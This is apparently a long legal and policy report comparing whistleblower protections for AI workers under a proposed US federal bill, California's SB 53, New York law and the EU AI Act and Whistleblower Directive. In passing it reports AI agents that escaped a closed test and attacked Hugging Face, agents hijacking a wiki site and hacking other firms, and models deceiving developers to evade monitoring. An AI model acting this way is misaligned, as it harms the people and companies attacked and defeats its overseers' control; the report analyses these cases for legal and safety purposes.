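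- Retaliation would be the legal presumption if the employer acted within 90 days of a report, as in California.
- A court could order the employer to keep the employee in her job while the case continued. The aviation procedure already allows provisional reinstatement, so this would add less than it appears to.
- Outside evaluators with written permission to test a company's systems would count as protected people.

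The 90-day presumption would have mattered in a recent dispute. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. If her concerns had qualified for protection, a presumption would have required OpenAI to produce evidence for its reason at the start. Employers could reasonably fear that staff who expected to lose their jobs would file a report to gain the presumption, but a company with records from before the report should be able to rebut the presumption.

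### What opponents might say

No AI company, trade association or senator appears to have published a detailed objection to the bill, though employers' lawyers knew about it. The law firm Fisher Phillips published *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) for employers a month after the bill was introduced. It also advertised a conference appearance by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who is the bill's main sponsor in the House.

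An employer who wanted to oppose the bill would have some good arguments. It covers every business that uses AI, so a supermarket could face a federal complaint over its stock-ordering software. The word "appropriately" is as unclear for companies as it is for workers, because a company cannot know in advance which response a judge will find adequate. Companies already subject to Sarbanes-Oxley, the law on federal contractors and state statutes would face another set of rules with another deadline.

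The security objection is stronger. The bill lets an employee describe exactly how someone could steal a state-of-the-art model to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, without requiring her to use a secure channel. Most congressional offices are poorly suited to storing such a description. Congress could reduce the risk by naming an office equipped to receive technical reports and requiring it to brief members. Protecting only reports to that office would be worse, because an employee could then be fired for writing to her own senator in good faith.

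### Eighteen months without a vote

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. By early 2026, the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025), listed a fourth Democrat as a cosponsor and no action beyond the bill's introduction.

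The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy, because it concerns employment. The Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, might have acted quickly. In June 2025, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Legal 500 also lists the Government Accountability Project and the Center for AI Policy as supporters.

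In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a committee vote or debate if no senator objects. An objector does not have to give a reason. Legal 500 reports the attempt but does not name anyone who objected, and the bill was still pending in November. Lau and colleagues write that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Grassley's may have been one of them, but that is a guess.

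The timing was bad in any case. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier in September, and the White House preferred voluntary commitments over new legislation. The dismissal of the three OpenAI researchers became public on 1 October, too late to influence the attempt.

If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not pass both chambers by 3 January, it will expire with this Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then be better, because four of its six cosponsors were Democrats. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Reintroduction would also be the easiest time to correct the filing deadline and the burden of proof, before anyone had to defend the old wording.

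### The larger AI bills

Several broader bills could affect AI whistleblowers even if the bills never mention them. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it into 11 bills for different House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

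The FRONTIER Act would require developers of these models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a new under secretary of commerce could license the reviewers, and that the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Reporters have concentrated on these powers and have not highlighted any clause protecting employees, though the 269-page draft could contain one.

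The FRONTIER Act would make the whistleblower bill much stronger if Congress passed both. An engineer who knew that her company had concealed an incident could tell a senator that it had broken federal law, without having to show that the danger was substantial and specific. Few federal laws now deal directly with AI safety, so the part of the whistleblower bill that covers violations would apply to few AI safety concerns.

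The June draft also carried a risk for whistleblowers because it would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years, or longer if Congress renewed it, and would have left in place state rules on how people use AI and laws of general application. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. A state law that specifically protects AI developers' employees fits neither exception, so a company could have argued that the draft overrode it too. Even if those protections had survived, there would have been fewer state safety duties whose breach an employee could report.

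A coalition of whistleblower groups had objected to this kind of trade in a letter the previous December (Transparency International U.S., 2025). The coalition wanted Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a national minimum standard, but never in exchange for overriding state law.

The whistleblower bill itself would not override state law. It has no clause on the subject, and the Supreme Court held in *English v. General Electric* (1990) that a federal whistleblower law for nuclear workers did not by itself displace a worker's state-law claims. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly preserves employees' other rights. Copying that provision into the AI bill would remove any doubt and meet the coalition's main concern.

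Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state AI laws that are less strict, Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Among newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither proposal would override stronger state laws, nor would the revised FRONTIER Act, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026.

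The SAFE AI Act could indirectly help employees. A government evaluator based at the company would presumably be a regulatory official, so an engineer who spoke to one informally would be making the kind of report that the whistleblower bill protects. Korbak's conversations with METR were not that kind of report.

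## California's law for employees of AI developers

California already protects some AI workers, though the federal bill has not yet had a vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of the Act requires developers to publish safety information, but its last part adds whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code, starting at section 1107. Unlike older California law, these rules protect people who report a danger even if no law has been broken. But they cover few employees and only very large dangers, and they may not protect someone who writes to a member of Congress.

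### Who has protection

The rules apply to frontier developers, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is classed as "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

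In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Both groups have probably grown, because SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in revenue, bought xAI in February, and other companies have released much stronger models since.

Most people at these companies are not "covered employees", a term the Act reserves for those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It lists four kinds of incident:

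- Someone gets hold of model weights without authorisation, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The institute thinks the law could cover anyone who works on information security, since weight theft is on the list, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. No court appears to have decided which reading is right. William Saunders, who worked on a safety team at OpenAI, might have qualified. Most of the "hundreds of other engineers" he said could have taken the company's models probably would not have qualified, even though any of them could have noticed the problem.

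The Act does not mention contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing. A contractor who works full time for a single company could argue that she is really an employee. Given that possibility, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note to employers, suggests that developers review their contractors' practices too.

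### What they may report

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer is putting the public in "specific and substantial danger" through what the Act calls a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

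A jailbreak qualifies if it yields that kind of help with weapons and the information is not already public. A jailbreak that helps a criminal hack a bank does not qualify, however large the theft, because a human is directing the attack. Loss of containment fits the wording better. But the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone, so an employee who reported it would need grounds to believe that the same weakness could lead to something far worse.

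Poor protection of model weights fits the Act least well, because the Act requires a model to do one of three things, and theft by a person is not among them. A security engineer would have to argue that a thief could use the model to make a weapon. The Act's mention of a developer's "storage" of a model helps her a little.

The institute worries mainly that nobody can calculate such figures for a new technology, and that people who are unsure whether a risk meets the threshold will keep quiet. It points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and that hundreds of deaths at different times might not either, since they would not come from a single incident.

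The second ground, a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, is much more useful for reporting a security flaw. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. If a company's framework says that only a small team can reach the weights, and an engineer finds that several hundred people can, she has evidence of a breach of state law without having to estimate how many people the flaw could kill. This partly addresses the 2024 open letter's complaint about unregulated risks.

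The company writes its own framework, though, and the Act requires it only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a vaguely worded commitment is hard to violate.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and an employee can report a failure to do so. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. If nobody was hurt, OpenAI's duty to tell the state would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in the way covered by the fourth kind of incident.

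### Whom they may tell

Covered employees may report to the state Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not define "federal authority", and the institute warns that the term may not include members of Congress. An engineer who wants to warn a senator would be safer writing to the Attorney General, who may pass employees' reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government. The Attorney General would decide whether to do so, and must first give strong consideration to trade secrets and security. The institute also notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law.

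A frontier developer may not make or enforce a policy or contract that stops a covered employee from making one of these reports, a stronger ban than anything in the federal bill. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one would probably now be unlawful if it kept a safety researcher from reporting to the Attorney General. Such an agreement could still forbid her to talk to journalists.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If her concern had no reasonable basis and the company identifies her, she may have no claim under the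 Act. The Act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her, and the small number of covered employees might make that easy.

### Proof and remedies

The Act uses the contributing-factor test and, unlike the federal bill, expressly applies it to lawsuits. An employee can ask a judge for an early order against the employer, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal, although the company may still dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct. For a researcher on a work visa, getting her job back quickly could matter more than damages two years later.

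The financial remedies are less clear. The new rules list only legal fees and court orders, which add to remedies in other laws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig tells employers to expect claims for any harm suffered. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for failing to publish a safety framework. The retaliation fine is less than a week's pay for the median Anthropic engineer.

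### How the bill shrank

The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Early drafts would have protected contractors, board members, corporate officers and all employees, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had proposed similarly wide coverage in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments replaced dozens of lines of SB 53 and introduced the narrow definition of a covered employee. In an analysis written days later, a committee cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

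It is not clear who asked for the change. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee released no records of direct communications with him or his staff. His office acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic later supported the bill.

Critics say the protection is largely an illusion. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the Act's language creates "a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a flaw would cause. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, was less dismissive and credited the Act with requiring companies to provide a secure internal channel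 and post notices of employees' rights.

The critics are right about who lost protection. But a covered employee can report a danger without waiting for harm, and she needs only reasonable cause, not proof of her prediction. The newspaper is wrong to say that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, employees have protection only after someone has died or been hurt. The requirement of death or injury comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who is a covered employee and what a company must tell the state.

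Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrowing. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate concern about their trade secrets. But trade secrets would be fairly safe even if every employee had protection, because the Act protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, not leaks to the press, and exempts reports from the public records law. Wiener's own defence was that the Act is the first he knows of to cover safety practices that break no law. Several federal laws already do that in other industries.

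### The older law, and the 90-day presumption

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a breach of a statute or regulation. SB 53 expressly leaves this protection in place. An engineer who trains models but is not a covered employee under SB 53 is therefore still protected if she reports that her company has broken its published safety framework. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the protection applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters to safety researchers because they are paid to find problems. It also applies if an employer retaliates because it wrongly believes an employee has reported something, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*.

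Since January 2024, another state law, SB 497, has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and the employer has to rebut that presumption. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers reports made under section 1102.5 but does not list the new chapter that SB 53 created. It therefore probably does not help an employee who reports a catastrophic danger but no violation of law.

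| | SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Frontier developers' employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Any employee |
| What | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of any federal or state law, or a local rule |
| To whom | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to act | Any government or law enforcement agency, a manager, a colleague with authority to act, or a public body holding an inquiry |
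| 90-day presumption | Probably not for dangers that break no law | Yes, through section 98.6 |

Section 1102.5 should protect an employee who testifies about a breach of the law at a Senate hearing, because a committee is a public body holding an inquiry. It is less clear whether it protects an employee who sends an unsolicited letter to a single senator, since a senator is not obviously an "agency".

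### The xAI lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who helped build the systems behind the chatbot Grok, is suing xAI under the older law. The company fired him on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, gives his account.

Kim says that from December 2024 he told managers that xAI was neglecting safety and that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to his warnings by saying "AI safety is useless". In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, and Kim moved to the safety team full time. The next month he sent the legal department a report on racial bias in the model. He briefed Elon Musk, who founded xAI, on Friday 12 September. The following Monday, Ba told him that the project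 was "not working out" and dismissed him, shortly before he was due to present his findings to the company's leaders. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected by phone and later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason for the dismissal.

Kim claims retaliation under sections 1102.5 and 98.6, and wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy. He also claims unfair competition and a breach of the duty of good faith, alleging that xAI acted partly to stop his equity from vesting.

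The timing helps him, since his report and his meeting with Musk both fall within 90 days of the dismissal. He will have a harder time showing that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking a law. He cites a federal ban on distributing weapons instructions, but it applies when the distributor knows that the recipient intends violence, which a chatbot company seldom knows. He also cites a state provision on AI, but the passage his lawyers quote only describes what "should" happen. His best argument may be that xAI misled customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, provided he made that complaint at the time.

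SB 53 would have suited part of his case better. By August he was collecting data on whether Grok could help make biological weapons, so he would probably have been a covered employee and could have reported that danger without naming a law that had been broken. Racial bias would not have counted as a catastrophic risk.

xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. No formal answer, ruling or settlement had come to light by early December 2026. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks runs, named Kim its president a week before he sued. xAI's lawyers will presumably mention this if Hendrycks testifies.

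### The October 2026 dismissals

No court has considered how these laws apply to the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. Nolan reports that within days of the dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said California protects reports made to the government or inside a company, but not reports to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

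Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were probably covered employees. Both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and both had written about monitoring models' reasoning, which is how a developer would catch the deception in the fourth kind of incident. Whether Jasmine Wang was covered is less certain. KJZZ reports that all three worked on safety teams, but a court would want to know what she was responsible for.

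Bullock's point about recipients is a bigger obstacle. METR and Redwood Research are neither government authorities nor managers at OpenAI. California's wording is narrower than the federal bill's because a colleague who receives a report must be an employee. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its use of outside assessors, but it does not protect staff who speak to them.

The researchers' own accounts weaken their legal position. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that was the real reason, it may have been unfair, but neither law clearly forbids it.

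The fired OpenAI researchers would have a stronger claim based on what they said inside the company. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni says he discussed hard-to-monitor designs with a board member and an executive, who probably both had authority over him. He would still need reasonable cause to believe that the designs threatened a catastrophe, or that OpenAI was breaking its published framework. If he had reported a breach of law in August, the 90-day presumption would apply and OpenAI would have to rebut it. If he had argued only that the designs were unwise, he would probably have no claim.

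Staff still at OpenAI can more safely report to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who at about the time of the dismissals issued the company an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity incidents. Section 1102.5 protects employees in any job who give his investigators evidence of a suspected breach of law.

### Company policies and the state's figures

SB 53 requires developers to have an internal reporting process and to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their reporting policies. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers in mid-2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy. Others may have done so since. If a policy is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether reports go to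 an independent person or to lawyers who represent the company.

California has not published how many reports it has received. The Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates the most powerful models but leaves whistleblower protection for employees to existing state law. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and a political fund backed by AI investors had lobbied Hochul to align the Act with SB 53.

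For employees, New York's older law is better than California's. It protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. It also covers individual contractors and includes members of Congress among the permitted recipients of reports. Workers must first try to tell the employer, unless the danger is imminent or they have another good reason not to. A contractor testing models in New York who then wrote to a senator about a danger that broke no law would have clearer protection than a safety researcher who sent the same letter from San Francisco.

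## The European Union's rules

The European Union's whistleblower law covers much of the economy and has applied to reports about artificial intelligence since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants, whom California's new rules leave out. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law and go through an approved channel, and many of the engineers who could see such a breach work in California.

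### How the AI Act borrowed an older law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains little about whistleblowers. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is a single sentence that applies *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, to people who report infringements of the Act.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, said this protection would begin only on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not change Article 87, so the date for whistleblower protection stayed the same. Until those rules apply, a nurse who reports faulty diagnostic software would have to rely on product-safety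 law, which the Directive already covered.

A directive requires governments to pass national laws, whereas a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state. The Directive's annex lists the EU laws it covers, and the EU did not add the AI Act to it. In a country whose national law copied the annex, an employer could argue that reports of AI Act violations have no protection until parliament updates the list. The employee has the better argument, because Article 87 is itself binding law, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

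### Which security flaws break the Act

The most important duties are in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code of practice that accompanies the Act was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

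These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). Poor protection of model weights is therefore a breach of EU law in itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner could not have made that claim about OpenAI's security in California in 2023. An employee who reports such a breach does not have to estimate how many people might die as a result of a theft, or find a promise that her company has broken.

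The Act does not define "adequate", but an engineer can compare her company's security measures with the code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires signatories to protect models against unauthorised release, access or theft, and to deal with insider risks. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

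Weak product filters are harder to classify. For the largest models, a jailbreak that gives useful help with weapons could show that the company has not reduced a systemic risk. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned the sale of AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This rule is meant to stop material like the fake images of Taylor Swift. It would not cover the image of a woman in her underwear that Copilot Designer produced when Shane Jones asked for a car accident, because she was not an identifiable person.

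The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers containment failures. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models were in a closed test, but they escaped and attacked a real company. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's "development", which is hard to reconcile with exempting everything that happens before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

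The Directive protects an employee if she has reasonable grounds, when she reports, to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording.

### Who has protection, and how they prove a case

The Directive covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors or suppliers. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It protects colleagues who help someone prepare a report, and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of it.

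The rule on proof is more generous to workers than the American contributing-factor test, which requires some evidence, if only the timing, that the report played a part. Under the Directive, a worker has to establish only that she made a report and suffered some harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The Directive does not specify how strong the employer's evidence must be, so this burden may be easier to meet than the American "clear and convincing" standard.

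Retaliation includes dismissal, poor references, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. Governments must ensure full compensation for whistleblowers and penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct a report or bring vexatious lawsuits, but the Directive lets each country set the amounts. Governments must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

Someone who reports a breach through the right channel does not violate any duty of secrecy, provided she reasonably believed that the information was necessary to reveal the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. No employment contract or arbitration clause can waive these rights, so OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a former employee with EU protection from reporting a breach to a regulator. The necessity requirement still limits what people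 can disclose. An engineer could send a regulator the access logs showing that 400 people can copy a model, but she could hardly justify sending the model itself. The Directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place.

### Regulators, lawmakers and the press

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can skip this channel and go straight to a public authority, whereas New York law normally expects them to try their employer first. An informal warning may not count as using the channel. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring, for example, might have had to send the same message to a designated person to be sure of protection.

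The Directive protects reports to the authorities that each country designates and to "relevant" EU institutions and bodies, but it does not mention members of parliament. An engineer who writes privately to a member of the European Parliament has probably not used an official channel, and she has not made the information public either, so she may not be protected under either route. The proposed American law is better on this point because it covers a letter to any member of Congress.

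However, the Directive protects some people who go to the press or post their concerns online, which Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy. A worker may disclose a breach publicly if:

- she has reported it to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time
- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible
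- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

An online guide by Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AIWI) describes the first condition as having reported "internally or externally". But under the Directive, a worker who has told only her employer must meet one of the other conditions before she goes public.

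Suppose an engineer reported unprotected weights to an authority on 1 September 2026. The authority would have until about 1 December to respond, or 1 March 2027 if it could justify taking longer. That is slow for AI, where OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, METR's findings and the dismissal of the three researchers all came within about three months. The engineer could argue that she did not have to wait before going public, because nobody can recall stolen weights and the damage would be irreversible. Even then, she would be wise to say that the weights were unprotected without explaining how to take them, since she would not need to explain that to reveal the breach.

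### The AI Office's reporting tool

The Commission opened a dedicated channel for AI insiders on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the world. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises, can use it to report breaches of the Act. The Office also welcomes information about other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. People who report such activities are protected from retaliation only if they reasonably believe the activities break a law that the Directive covers.

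Users can stay anonymous throughout. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they submit documents in any EU language through a secure inbox, where they can also follow the case and answer questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether the matter is within its powers, and reports back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI says that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details. AIWI had some input into the channel's policies, so its praise is not entirely independent. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

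The AI Office also has a general complaints tool, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says that it is not anonymous and does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. An engineer who used it to report poor protection of model weights would reveal her name, and her complaint would be excluded.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the whistleblower tool has received, and no public information connects the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic to one. The AI Office's new powers give it more reason to want such reports. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, and in some of them it asked developers how they protect models against physical, human and AI-related risks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can fine developers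 up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misleading answers and for breaches of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. An engineer who knows that her company's answer was false has a clear breach to report, even if lawyers still disagree about internal testing.

### Paris and San Francisco

Suppose two engineers work on the same model, which their American employer sells in Europe and which is large enough for Article 55 to apply. One works in Paris under a French contract and the other in San Francisco under a Californian one. In November 2026 both discover that several hundred colleagues can copy the model's weights, and each sends the same access logs to the AI Office. The company identifies both engineers and dismisses them.

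The engineer in Paris has a strong case. She reported a suspected breach of EU law to an EU body with the power to act on it. French law was broadened in 2022 to cover any breach of EU law, so the Directive's outdated annex should not matter. The Directive also covers breaches at other organisations she deals with through her work, so it does not matter that the weights are on her parent company's servers in the United States. Once she proved that she had made the report and been dismissed, the company would have to justify the dismissal. Her case would be weaker if the logs concerned a model still in development, because the company would say that the Act did not yet apply to it, and she would have to show that it was reasonable to think it did. Koivula and Koch expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, so she might also send her report to France's Défenseur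 des droits, which can pass it on.

Her colleague in San Francisco may use the tool too, but AIWI says she gets no EU protection from retaliation. Protection depends more on the job than on nationality. Koivula and Koch write that someone outside the EU with an EU employment contract is covered, so a French employee posted to San Francisco probably would be.

Californian law gives her limited protection. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the AI Office is neither. Under section 1102.5, she could argue that the logs also revealed a breach of the company's published safety framework and that the AI Office is a "government agency", but a court might decide that the term covers only American agencies. The company could also sue her over trade secrets, because the federal immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. Sending the logs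 to California's Attorney General would be safer, and she could then decide whether to write to Brussels. If the company had misled its shareholders about security, AIWI suggests that she might also qualify for protection through the SEC. Otherwise she depends on staying anonymous, and the logs may show who downloaded them.

### National differences and foreign employers

Protection also varies within the EU. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had passed a whistleblower law by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission review had found several of the laws deficient, including in the subjects they covered and their measures against retaliation. Some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports, and restrictions on going public differ by country. When the guide was written, Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not designated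 anyone to receive reports about AI.

The rules are harder to enforce against an employer with no European office. If the Paris engineer worked remotely for a Californian company, a French court could still hear her case, and a clause choosing Californian law could not remove the basic protections of French employment law. Californian courts would usually enforce a French judgment for money, but they would be unlikely to enforce an order to give her back her job. Her shares would probably come from the American company under a separate agreement governed by American law, so she might win her salary in Paris and still have to go to court in the United States over the shares.

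## Security staff at Twitter and WhatsApp: protection through securities law

The engineer in San Francisco might have a better case if her company had misled its shareholders about security, as two American security managers have accused their employers of doing. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, went to federal regulators in July 2022, and Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. Neither man worked on AI, but both alleged, much as William Saunders did about OpenAI, that too many employees could reach the company's most sensitive data and that nobody would have noticed if one of them took it.

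### Zatko's disclosure

Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", joined Twitter on 16 November 2020, a few months after hackers had used its internal tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other famous users. Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, dismissed him on 19 January 2022. That July his lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid sent a disclosure to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. It alleged "extreme, egregious deficiencies" in every area he had managed. He also accused Twitter of deceiving regulators, investors and its own board, as Schweller (2022) reported in *Former Twitter Security Chief Files Whistleblower Disclosure Alleging “Egregious Deficiencies”*.

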